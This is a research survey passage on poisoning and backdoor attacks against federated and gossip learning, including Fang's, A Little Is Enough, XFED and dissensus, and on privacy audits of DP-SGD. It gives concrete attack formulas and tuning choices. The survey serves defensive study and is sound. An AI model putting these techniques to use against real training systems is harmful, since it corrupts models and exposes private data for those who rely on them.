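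Other robust rules can stop two parts of a network from learning from each other, even without an attacker. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one group of nodes had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other had only 5 to 9. Three earlier defences, including the trimmed mean, reached 50% accuracy, because the nodes on the link between the groups ignored the one message from the other group as an outlier. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging.

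To test their own defence, they designed the dissensus attack, which cancels the pull of honest neighbours. If honest node i holds the model xᵢ, each Byzantine neighbour j sends it

xⱼ = xᵢ − ε · [Σₖ Wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ)] / [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ],

where W contains the averaging weights, k runs over i's honest neighbours, and the sum in the denominator runs over its Byzantine ones. Suppose that node i holds 0, two honest neighbours each hold 1 with a weight of one quarter, and one Byzantine neighbour also has a weight of one quarter. The honest pull is 0.5. With ε = 1, the attacker sends −2, whose pull is −0.5, and the node does not move at all. With a larger ε, the node moves away from its honest neighbours.

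This calculation needs more local knowledge than Zhang and Zhu's attack does. The attacker must know who the victim's honest neighbours are, the weight the victim gives each of them, and their current models, but nothing about distant parts of the network. Accuracy fell sharply as He and colleagues gave the attackers more weight in the two-group network. Eventually the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within either group, which suggests that the groups had settled on different solutions.

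### Breakdown and the shape of the network

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) uses two numbers to determine how much Byzantine influence a network can withstand before no algorithm can guarantee an improvement. The first, b, is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest node. If every link has a weight of 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has. The second, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian has each node's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight in the entries for the two nodes it joins. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. μ₂ is low when only a few links connect two large parts of the network, and 0 if the network is disconnected.

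A communication round is useful if it brings honest nodes' values closer, on average, to the mean they started with. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this on the basis of b and μ₂ if

2b ≥ μ₂.

If every node is linked to every other, μ₂ is the number of honest nodes and b is the number of Byzantine ones. A guarantee then requires that fewer than a third of all nodes are Byzantine, compared with fewer than half when there is an honest server. Without a server, a Byzantine node can send different messages to different neighbours.

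For two triangles of honest nodes joined by a bridge, μ₂ is 0.44. A single Byzantine node linked to any of them makes 2b equal to 2, well above the limit of 0.44. Linking all six honest nodes to each other raises μ₂ to 6, so the same Byzantine node is within the limit. Extra links within each group do not solve the problem. Gaucher and colleagues show that a network can break down at this limit however many honest neighbours each node has.

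The theorem establishes that past the limit, some network with the same b and μ₂ defeats any algorithm, but a particular network may withstand more. Whether a network is past the limit also depends on which nodes are Byzantine. If the attacker in the two-triangle network takes over a corner, the other five nodes stay connected and μ₂ is about 0.52. If it takes over an end of the bridge, μ₂ falls to 0. An attacker that knows the network can therefore choose nodes that push it past the limit when the same number of randomly placed nodes would not.

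The best practical rule in the paper needs a wider margin, 4b < μ₂, which allows fewer than one fifth of the nodes to be Byzantine in a fully linked network. Under this rule, each node sums the differences between its neighbours' models and its own after clipping the largest ones. Another version reaches the limit of 2b, but it requires nodes to know which of their neighbours are Byzantine.

Gaucher and colleagues also built the Spectral Heterogeneity attack, which uses a map of the whole honest network. It targets the disagreement that lasts longest over many rounds of gossip, whereas the dissensus attack maximizes disagreement only in the next round. The new attack assigns each node a number from the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for μ₂. For the two triangles, these numbers are 1, 1 and 0.56 on one side of the bridge and −0.56, −1 and −1 on the other. The attackers push nodes with positive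 numbers one way and nodes with negative numbers the other way, which splits the network at its weakest point.

In a test on handwritten digits, this attack did more harm than either dissensus or A Little Is Enough against three of four defences. The fourth, the practical rule above, held up well. The comparison suggests that a map of the whole network can help an attacker even when its nodes stay where they are. However, this attack also uses a combination of all the honest nodes' current models and plans further ahead than dissensus does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map.

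### Can an attacker find out the topology?

Attackers can learn something about a network by taking part in it. In *DBA-DFL*, for example, the attacker uses signature images to find the distances between its own nodes, though these don't give it a full map of the network.

Plain averaging may let an attacker work out which nodes are linked. After a round of gossip, a node's new model is a weighted sum of old ones, and a weight of zero means there is no link. Suppose an attacker sees the new model and the old models of every node that might have contributed to it. Each parameter then gives one equation for the unknown weights. A model with a million parameters gives a million equations for perhaps a few dozen weights, so the attacker can usually solve for them and identify the links.

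The attacker sees only the models of neighbouring nodes, so it must be well connected to map much of the network. Nodes also train on their own data between rounds, which changes their models in ways the equations do not include. These changes may be small late in training, so the attacker could try to fit the weights then, but by that point the neighbours' models may be too similar to tell apart. Robust rules make the weights even harder to fit, because the weight a node actually gives a neighbour can change from round to round.

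Knowing the network's layout can also help an attacker recover private information. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) considers nodes that use secure aggregation, which reveals only combined updates. Colluding nodes use the matrix of averaging weights to write what they receive as linear equations in the honest nodes' models. They then remove redundant links and solve the remaining problem. They can recover the gradients exactly only in the first round, but that is enough for the attack.

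Even an accurate map of the network can go out of date if nodes or links fail. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this by making them fail at random after the attacker had chosen its positions. In the networks of nearby nodes, final accuracy under the spread-out attack with moves towards the centre was 21.9% when 10% of nodes and 2% of links failed. It was 27.6% when 30% of nodes and 20% of links failed, though attacks that used the map still did the most harm in that setting. In thinly linked networks with hubs, choosing the attacker's positions at random gave the lowest final accuracy in all but the mildest of the four failure settings.

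## Poisoning experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge

When a server runs the training, researchers can keep the data, the aggregation rule and the number of compromised workers the same and change only what the attacker knows. Fang and colleagues made this comparison for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In most of their tests the partial-knowledge attacker did nearly as much damage as the full-knowledge one, but in a few it did less than half as much.

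### Pushing the model backwards

Their attacker first works out which way each parameter would move if nobody attacked. Let sⱼ be 1 if parameter j would rise and −1 if it would fall. If w is the model that the server would have produced and w′ is the one it produces under attack, the attacker tries to maximize

Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

in every round.

With full knowledge, the attacker can use the honest workers' models to compute sⱼ, the direction in which each global parameter would move without an attack. Against Krum, it takes the previous global model and shifts every parameter by λ in the opposite direction. It starts with λ at a proven upper bound and halves it until Krum, run on all the models, selects the false one. Against the trimmed mean, if a parameter would rise without the attack, all the compromised workers send values below the lowest honest one. The rule then discards the false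 values along with an equal number of the highest honest values. How far below the honest values they are doesn't affect the result, but Fang and colleagues keep them close to the honest range so that they look less suspicious.

With partial knowledge, the attacker trains its own workers honestly, averages their models and uses the average to guess each sⱼ. To attack Krum, it tests the false model by running Krum on that model and its own clean ones. To attack the trimmed mean, it computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across its own workers and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. If the parameters are normally distributed, a value that far out lies beyond all 80 honest values with a probability of 90% to 99.8%.

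The table shows test error rates with 100 workers, 20 of them compromised. The workers' data differed moderately because the researchers divided the workers into one group per class and sent half of each class's examples to that class's group.

| Data and model | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
| | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
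| | Median | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| Digits, neural network | Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| | Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| | Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Clothing, neural network | Krum | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| | Trimmed mean | 10% | 26% | 28% |
| | Median | 9% | 21% | 29% |
| Bowel tissue, neural network | Krum | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| | Trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| | Median | 17% | 57% | 63% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | Krum | 3% | 17% | 17% |
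| | Trimmed mean | 2% | 14% | 15% |
| | Median | 3% | 17% | 18% |

In 11 of the 15 rows, the partial-knowledge attacker raised the error by more than four fifths as much as the full-knowledge attacker did. Some of these rows could hardly have shown a difference. With ten types of clothing, guessing gives an error of 90%, and the partial-knowledge attack on Krum had already reached that.

The largest gap came with the trimmed mean and logistic regression, where partial knowledge added 11 percentage points to the error and full knowledge added 40. Wrong guesses about direction probably explain much of the gap. In a test of the trimmed mean with a neural network trained on digits, the partial-knowledge attacker guessed 76% of the directions correctly. If every parameter moved equally far, the 24% it got wrong would cancel part of the attack and leave about half of its total push. The attack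 should lose less than that in practice, because the attacker is most likely to guess wrong about parameters that would barely have moved.

The gap between partial-knowledge and full-knowledge attacks also depends on which model the server keeps. When the server kept the most accurate model from any round instead of the last one, the partial-knowledge attack on the median raised the neural network's error on digits to only 11%, while the full-knowledge attack still raised it to 32%.

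### When the attacker does not know the aggregation rule

Fang and colleagues also tested partial-knowledge attacks designed for one aggregation rule against servers that used another. With logistic regression on handwritten digits, their attack on Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%. Their attack on the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14%, probably because it set every parameter three or four standard deviations from the mean, which put the false model too far from the others for Krum to select it. In this experiment, guessing the wrong rule hurt the attacker far more than not knowing the honest workers' models, which lowered the error the attack caused by only a few percentage points.

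Other wrong guesses about the aggregation rule weakened the attack less. The attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error from 12% to 15%, compared with 25% for the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Against the median, the Krum attack raised the error from 13% to 18%, and the trimmed-mean attack raised it to 20%.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested all four combinations of knowing or not knowing the rule and the honest updates. Their attacker starts from the average of the clean updates it knows and adds a push in some harmful direction:

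false update = average + γ · direction.

If the attacker knows the rule, it runs the rule on the updates it has and adjusts γ to do as much harm as possible. Otherwise, it uses one of two general attacks. Min-Max keeps the false update no further from any clean update than the two most distant clean updates are from each other. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances, which usually keeps the false update closer to the clean updates.

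The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy these attacks removed when 20% of the workers were compromised. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, classified here with the neural network AlexNet. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters, with one writer's characters on each worker. The last two columns give the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum, which slightly overstates the accuracy loss an attacker could expect to cause without knowing in advance which to choose.

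| Data | Rule | Knows rule and updates | Knows rule only | Knows updates only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| | Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| | Median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| Digits | Krum | 33.9 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
| | Trimmed mean | 11.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| | Median | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| FEMNIST | Krum | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
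| | Trimmed mean | 24.3 | 20.1 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| | Median | 30.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates did at least two thirds as much damage as one who knew both. Against the median, the two attackers did almost exactly the same damage. The full study covers 35 combinations of data, model and defence. In 23 of them, hiding the honest updates from an attacker who knew the rule reduced the damage by less than two points, or increased it. In eight, it reduced the damage by more than nine points.

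Knowing the honest updates helped the attacker little against the trimmed mean in these tests, although it had helped a lot in Fang and colleagues' test with logistic regression. The attacks use this knowledge differently. Fang and colleagues' attacker has to guess which way each parameter is heading. On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that their attack worked best against every rule but Krum when it shifted all the values the same way, each in proportion to its spread. Their attacker has to estimate the spread but doesn't need to guess where the model is heading.

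The attacker also has to choose the direction of its push, and this can matter more than seeing the honest updates. Against Krum on digits, pushing against the average update raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing every value by the same amount against its sign lowered accuracy by 24.1 points. The attacker can find the more damaging direction without access to the other workers. With 20 compromised workers out of 100, it can use its own data to simulate a small federation of 20 honest workers and 4 malicious ones, and try each direction there. The direction that did the most damage in these simulations also did the most damage in the real training.

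### Estimating the honest updates

In both studies, an attacker who cannot see the honest updates estimates them from the compromised workers. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) built an attack on this idea and called it the first "non-omniscient" attack on distributed learning. Defences at the time looked for updates far from the honest ones, so the attacker shifts each parameter z standard deviations from its mean, keeping z small enough for the update to pass as honest.

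Suppose that 24 of 50 workers are compromised and the server uses the median. The attacker needs 26 values on its side for a majority, so two honest workers must happen to report something even more extreme than its false value. Baruch and colleagues look for the point that 48 out of 50 values should fall below, which gives z = 1.75. But only 26 of the 50 workers are honest. For two of those to lie beyond the false value, 24 out of 26 must lie below it, so

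Φ(z) = 24/26 ≈ 0.923, and z ≈ 1.4,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. At 1.75 standard deviations, the chance that at least two honest workers lie further out is only about 28% for any one parameter. It is about 60% at 1.4 and 93% at 1. If too few do, the attacker still loses little, because the median then falls among the highest honest values anyway.

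An attacker facing only the median would not need this calculation. It could send enormous values, and the median would be the average of the two highest honest values. The small shift is useful because the same false update also works against other rules. With these numbers, Krum scores each update by adding up its 24 smallest squared distances to the others. The 24 false updates are identical, so each one's score includes 23 zeros, and Krum picks one of them.

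The attacker needs only the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, and can estimate both from a modest sample. If all the workers' data come from the same source, the average of 24 clean updates is typically within 0.2 standard deviations (1/√24) of the true mean, and the estimated standard deviation is within about 15% of the true value. The accuracy depends on how many workers the attacker controls, and is the same with 26 honest workers as with 26,000.

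Guessing a direction is harder. If a parameter's honest updates average 0.17 standard deviations above zero, a single worker's update has the right sign about 57% of the time, the average of 10 updates has it 70% of the time, and the average of 20 has it 78% of the time. Fang and colleagues measured similar rates. Their attacker guessed 72% of directions correctly with 10 of 50 workers compromised, and 76% with 20 of 100 compromised.

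*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) reports that an attacker controlling 20% of the workers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 50%. The attack could also plant backdoors in models trained on digits and CIFAR-10 without harming overall accuracy. According to the abstract of the paper's final version, the variance between workers' gradients must be high enough for the attack to work, because the noise in honest gradients hides the false updates. One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their assumptions. The criticism is partly fair, since Krum's original guarantee, for instance, allows at most 23 Byzantine workers out of 50 and assumes that the gradient is several times larger than the noise. The attack is still useful evidence, because ordinary training often breaks those assumptions and a defender might not notice.

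Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later ran this attack with and without knowledge of the honest updates. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the average damage across seven defences was 17.2 points with that knowledge and 17.0 without it. On FEMNIST, where the workers' data differ, the average damage fell from 12.7 points to 8.2 without that knowledge.

### Attackers that do not communicate

The partial-knowledge attackers described so far pool information from their compromised workers. *XFED* removes this advantage too. Each compromised worker has access only to its own data and the global models it receives. It has no information about the server's defence and exchanges nothing with the other compromised workers. The paper describes a scenario in which malware infects many phones and then works on each one independently, without a central controller that could expose the attack.

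One worker cannot measure the spread among workers from its own single update, so it uses the history of the global model. In each round, it records how much every parameter has changed since the last round. For each parameter it takes the median of these changes and their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. It then computes

μ = ‖median + 4 · deviation‖

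and moves its honest update a distance μ in the opposite direction. The idea is that the server accepted steps of roughly this size before, so a false update of similar size should not stand out.

*XFED* compares this attack with six older ones. Two use fake workers and need only the global models. The table covers the other four, which assume more knowledge than *XFED* does. In all four, the attacker can see the updates of every compromised worker but not those of honest workers. In Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker also knows the aggregation rule. The figures show the accuracy lost on digits, in percentage points, with 20 of 100 workers compromised. Fang and colleagues' attack has no version for the last three defences.

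| Defence | *XFED* | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | – | 25.2 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | – | 34.1 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | – | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

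Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that score best under Krum's rule. SignGuard and FLAME are designed to remove unusual updates before averaging. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own small set of trusted data.

The attack tailored to the aggregation rule did more damage than *XFED* against three of the four defences where the two could be compared. *XFED* beat other attacks by the widest margins against SignGuard and FLAME, but no attack tailored to either defence was tested. The results therefore show that SignGuard and FLAME fail against an attacker who knows very little, but not how that attacker compares with one who knows the defence.

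*XFED* needs a series of global models to set the size of its push. An institution that takes part in every round would have one. A phone picked for one round in a hundred would receive only a few widely spaced models, unless the attacker could get the rest another way. There is also some reason for caution about the paper's figures, because in two of its test settings the results of three older attacks against the four simplest rules are almost identical, although those of the other attacks differ.

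When *XFED* retested older attacks in 2026, the earlier rankings did not hold up well. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found that, against the trimmed mean on digits, the partial-knowledge version of Fang and colleagues' attack removed only 1.7 points of accuracy, while Min-Max removed 8.9. In *XFED*, the same attack removed 21.3 points and beat Min-Max. In the original study, it removed 8. All three tests used 20 compromised workers out of 100, but their networks and training settings differed, and only the original gave workers different kinds of data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also measured the best model from any round, while *XFED* averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which would tend to make an attack look more harmful. The three results for this attack differ by up to almost 20 points, which is more than most of the gaps between full and partial knowledge within any one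 study. *XFED* did not test a full-knowledge attacker, so it adds no new measurement of those gaps.

### Why a less informed attack can win

In several of these experiments, the attack with less knowledge did more harm. This is compatible with the proof that more knowledge cannot reduce the worst case, because the proof compares only the best possible attacks. A compromised worker that shares information with others could ignore that information and run *XFED*.

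As a baseline attack, Fang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each parameter using the clean models of all 100 workers, then had the compromised workers send random draws from it. Although this attack uses every honest worker's model, it left the error of a logistic regression digit classifier trained with Krum at 13%, slightly lower than with no attack. The random draws look like honest updates, so there was little reason to expect them to do harm. The partial-knowledge attack raised the error to 72%.

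Knowing the honest updates can even lead an attacker to improve the model by accident. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave the A Little Is Enough attack all the honest updates and ran it against Krum on a data set of shopping records. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points. Krum normally adopts one worker's noisy update, and the false update was evidently better because it was a slightly shifted average of many workers' updates.

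Both versions of *XFED* give the attacker the same knowledge, so any difference in the damage they do comes from the method. One opposes the worker's own update in proportion to the size of each value, and the other opposes every value by the same amount. Against FLAME on digits, the first reduced accuracy by 79.2 points and the second by 3.4.

In other cases the informed attacker lacks a capability. Fang and colleagues gave a data-poisoning attack access to the training data of all 100 workers and ran it for ten days on a graphics card to produce 240 false examples. Spreading these examples across the 20 compromised workers raised Krum's error from 23% to 25%. An attacker who knew only its own workers' data but could send false models raised the error to 85%.

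Attacks can also make poor use of the attacker's knowledge by planning only one round at a time. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks, including those of Fang, Baruch and Shejwalkar and their colleagues, coordinate the false updates within a round but don't keep them consistent between rounds. An attacker who recomputes the most harmful updates from scratch each round may partly reverse the effect of earlier ones. *PoisonedFL* pushes in the same direction every round and needs only the global models, not the honest updates.

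Some of the cases where an attacker did better with less knowledge may be due to chance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a new model for each type of attacker and averaged only three runs, and they attribute the cases where less knowledge did slightly better to this randomness. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the largest difference. Against the trimmed mean on the shopping data, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 16.9 percentage points when the attacker knew the honest updates and by 26.8 when the attacker did not. One possible reason is that the two most distant updates in a small sample are usually closer together than in a large one, so an attacker with fewer updates makes a smaller change, which may be harder for the trimmed mean to discard.

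### When knowing the honest updates helps

Estimates of the honest updates made from compromised workers' data should be worst when the honest workers' data are different. Compromising more workers reduces random error in the estimate, but doesn't correct the error caused by that difference. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results fit this. On FEMNIST, where workers' data differ, an attacker who knew the defence but couldn't see the honest updates did less damage than one who could, by an average of 9.6 points across seven defences. On the three data sets where workers had similar data, the average reduction was between 0.4 and 6.3 points, depending on the data and model.

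On FEMNIST, the server also picked only 60 of the 3,400 workers in each round, while on the other data sets every worker took part every time. With 20% of workers compromised, the attacker had about 12 workers in a typical round. This sampling could be part of the reason knowledge helped the attacker more on FEMNIST, along with the differences between writers.

A separate test on CIFAR-10 changed only the sampling, so that the server picked 10 of the 50 workers per round and the attacker controlled two of those on average. With the AlexNet neural network, hiding the honest updates from the attacker reduced the damage by an average of 5.7 points, up from 2.3, even though the attacks did less damage overall. Against Krum, the reduction rose from 0.5 points to 18.2. With VGG11, however, the average reduction fell from 6.3 points to 3.3, about the same proportion of the damage as before. The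 evidence that knowledge helps an attacker more when it controls few workers is therefore mixed, although the arithmetic of estimation gives good reason to expect it.

Knowledge of the honest updates also helps when only a narrow range of false updates will work. Krum adopts a single update, so a false update that is slightly too extreme has no effect. Across the five combinations of data and model, hiding the honest updates from the attacker reduced the damage to Krum by an average of 11 points, but to the trimmed mean by only 1.4. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give a similar explanation: an attacker who knows every honest update can tune its own to exactly what Krum will accept, whereas honest updates always have some influence under rules that combine many updates.

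A backdoor attacker also needs less precision than its goal might suggest. It wants one particular wrong answer and normal behaviour otherwise, but it can get that answer in many ways. Baruch and colleagues' attacker searches for any set of parameters within the permitted range that produces the backdoor, and it needs only its own workers' data to estimate that range.

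## Privacy audits at different levels of attacker knowledge

Some attackers want to learn about the training data rather than damage the model. One common kind of privacy guarantee sets a proven limit on how much can leak, expressed as a number, ε (epsilon). Researchers can measure the leak from an attack on the same scale, then gradually give the attacker more knowledge or capability and see how close the measured leak comes to the limit.

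### A guarantee against an attacker who knows every other record

Differential privacy compares what a training algorithm M produces from two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair, either way round, and every set S of possible outputs. The term δ is a small allowance for failure. If it is negligible, one record can make any output at most e^ε times more or less likely. That factor is 2.7 when ε is 1, about 55 when it is 4 and about 22,000 when it is 10. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a patient's record was or was not in the data. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 73% sure that it was if ε is 1, but 98% sure if ε is 4.

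The probabilities in the formula come only from the algorithm's own random choices, and the inequality holds for every D. The guarantee therefore protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the others. However, the attacker must not know the random choices, or it could subtract the noise that hides the record.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each round, the algorithm picks a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each record. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model. The privacy proof combines the possible leaks from all the rounds. It assumes that the attacker sees the model after every round and that the disputed record can produce any gradient up to length C.

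It matters whether these assumptions are too generous, because strong guarantees reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for the CIFAR-10 photographs in which the best accuracy was 60% with an ε of about 1. Exceeding 80% took an ε of about 8, which allows a factor of 3,000. People who train models at that level are relying on the true leak being much smaller than the proven limit.

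### Turning guesses into a value of ε

An audit tests this by running an attack. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without it, and the attacker guesses which are which. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that the attacker identifies correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other models that it wrongly says contained the record. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

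ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the attacker correctly identifies 20% of the models trained with the record and mistakes 1% of the others for them, and δ is close to zero, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. With the same 1% false positive rate, an ε of 2 allows a true positive rate of at most 7.4%, so a proof that ε is at most 2 would have to be wrong, or the software would not match it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports finding software bugs by auditing. A second formula swaps the roles of the two kinds of error, and the auditor uses whichever formula gives the higher minimum for ε.

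The auditor also has to allow for luck, and doing so can greatly lower the measured ε. In one test in *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), the attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Without a correction for luck, these rates give an ε of 2.1. But the false positive rate was based on only one or two errors, and the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence was 0.31. Even an attacker who guessed correctly in all 1,000 trials would have shown only that ε was at least 5.6. A low measured ε can therefore mean that the attack was weak or that the auditor trained too few models.

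### From queries to a chosen data set

Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers against DP-SGD, each with more knowledge or capability than the one before.

| Attacker | What it gains | Type of gain | Measured ε | Proven ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries the final model about a random record | – | – | 0.31 | 4 |
| Crafts the record | Choice of record | Capability | Higher than for a random record | – |
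| Sees every intermediate model | All earlier models | Knowledge | 0.25 | 2 |
| Crafts a new record each round | Repeated choice | Capability | 0.37 | 2 |
| Inserts a gradient directly | Choice of gradient | Capability | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chooses the whole data set | Choice of all other records | Capability | 3.6 | 4 |

The measured values cannot all be compared directly, because the rows have different proven values and, in some cases, use different data. Only the 0.25 and the 0.37 come from the same setting, a model trained on shopping records.

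The first attacker treats a low loss (a small prediction error) on the record as a sign that the model trained on it. The second applies the same test to a record that it has altered to be as memorable as possible. The fifth looks for a watermark instead. It finds parameters that training barely changes, uses its gradient to push them apart, and checks whether they moved. The last attacker chooses a data set that the starting model already fits perfectly, so the other records produce no gradients to obscure the watermark. It also sets the learning rate to zero, which the guarantee permits even though no real trainer would do it.

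Only one of the five steps, letting the attacker see every intermediate model, adds knowledge without adding capability. This helped the attacker only slightly at first. It helped more once the attacker could also craft a new record for each round, because the attacker could then respond to the latest model.

These audits do not really test how an attacker's knowledge of the data affects the results. Every attacker receives the full data set, but the first four base their guesses only on losses for a single record. They would have gotten the same results knowing nothing about the other records beyond what they needed to set a threshold and craft that record.

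A real attacker does not necessarily need every capability in the table. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient took part in a study cannot choose the patient's record. An auditor chooses the record as a substitute for finding the person whom the model exposes most, such as the only member of a minority group in the data. In federated learning, by contrast, workers can send any gradient and see intermediate models, as Nasr and colleagues point out. A phone that takes part only once would still see just one intermediate model.

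Nasr and colleagues describe the improvement from the last step as significant when they report the result, but as marginal in their conclusion. Later work suggests that a real attacker would not need that step. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* found leaks close to the proven limit on ordinary data sets, provided the attacker saw every model update.

### Seeing only the final model

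Most organisations release only the final model, and early audits of this setting found much smaller leaks than the proofs allow. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) had already used poisoned records to make the leak easier to detect. The remaining gap could mean either that hiding the intermediate models protects people or that nobody had found the best attack.

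Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, closed much of the gap by choosing the model's starting parameters. They trained the model without privacy on similar data, so that when private training began, ordinary records produced small gradients and the gradient of the target record, a blank image, stood out. The table shows the average measured ε when the proven value was 10.

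| Data | Ordinary start | Chosen start |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The attacker in both columns knows the same things, so the improvement comes from what the attacker can do. An attacker could plausibly have this capability when an organisation starts from a model that a stranger has published. At a proven ε of 1, however, the same method measured only 0.08 for digits and 0.00 for CIFAR-10. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this partly to training only 200 models per audit.

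*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) instead lets the attacker choose a sequence of gradients before training starts. The simplest attacker picks one parameter at random and puts the full permitted length C into it in every gradient. After training, it checks how far that parameter has moved from its starting value. In large networks, the measured leak equaled the proven limit, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection to a record used in every round.

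Suppose the noise in each round has a standard deviation of 10C, and training lasts 100 rounds. The inserted gradients, each of size C, add up to 100C. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so its total standard deviation is √100 × 10C, which is also 100C. An attacker who watched every round would see a gradient of size C in noise of 10C each time, and could do no better than add up the results. The final model already contains this sum. The other records barely interfere, because their gradients are spread over a huge number of parameters.

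In a network with only 68 parameters, the other records did interfere, and choosing a parameter at random no longer worked as well. A second attacker used the data set, the starting parameters and the batches to simulate the training and find the parameter that would change least. This attacker again came close to the proven limit. This is one of the few cases in this literature where knowing the other records clearly made an attack stronger.

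Seeing the intermediate models becomes useful when a record appears only occasionally. If the attacker's gradient enters every 25th round, 100 insertions take 2,500 rounds, and the total noise grows to √2,500 × 10C = 500C. The push is still 100C, so it is five times harder to detect than before. An attacker who saw every model could ignore the 24 rounds between insertions. Cebere and colleagues measured leaks below the proven limit when they inserted the gradient every 5th or 25th round. Occasional insertion is closer to ordinary training, because with batches of 128, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would appear about once in 390 rounds.

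### Slack in the proof or weakness in the attack

Cebere and colleagues then gave the attacker control over how all later gradients respond. The attacker inserts a gradient only in the first round. If that gradient pushes the model past a certain point, every later gradient pushes it further in the same direction. Otherwise, every later gradient pushes it the other way. When the batches were large compared with the noise, the measured leak reached the proven limit even though the attacker saw only the final model. *It's Our Loss* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a specially built loss function.

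With small batches, the measured leak stayed below the limit, though it levelled off above zero. This is evidence that the proof overstates the leak in that setting, since the attack was designed to be as harmful as possible, but nobody has ruled out a better one. The large-batch result is also weak evidence about ordinary data, and Cebere and colleagues doubt that a real record could steer all the later gradients this way.

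The early gap between the measured privacy leak and the proven limit came partly from weak attacks, but the stronger attacks closed it by giving the attacker more capabilities. For an attacker who sees only the final model and cannot choose the starting parameters or the gradients, the true leak could still be well below the proven limit.

Modi and colleagues show how hard this is to settle. They changed DP-SGD so that it periodically drops the records that score highest on some measure of oddness, such as gradient size. Against a wide range of audits that insert an unusual record and examine the final model, the measured ε fell to nearly zero, with little loss of accuracy. The proven ε stayed the same because, if two data sets differ in one record and the algorithm drops the top scorer from each, the remaining data sets still differ in at most one record. For example, if the scores are 7,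 5 and 3, filtering leaves 5 and 3. If a record that scores 9 is added first, filtering leaves 7, 5 and 3.

In that example, the filter removes the added record but keeps the record that scored 7, which it would have removed if the other had not been added. An attacker who knew the whole data set could try to detect the record that scored 7 instead. Modi and colleagues checked whether their filter exposed other records and found no leak comparable to the original one. They also tried inserting records designed to get past the filter, and still measured smaller leaks than without it. They conclude that either the filter improves privacy or existing audits miss some leaks.

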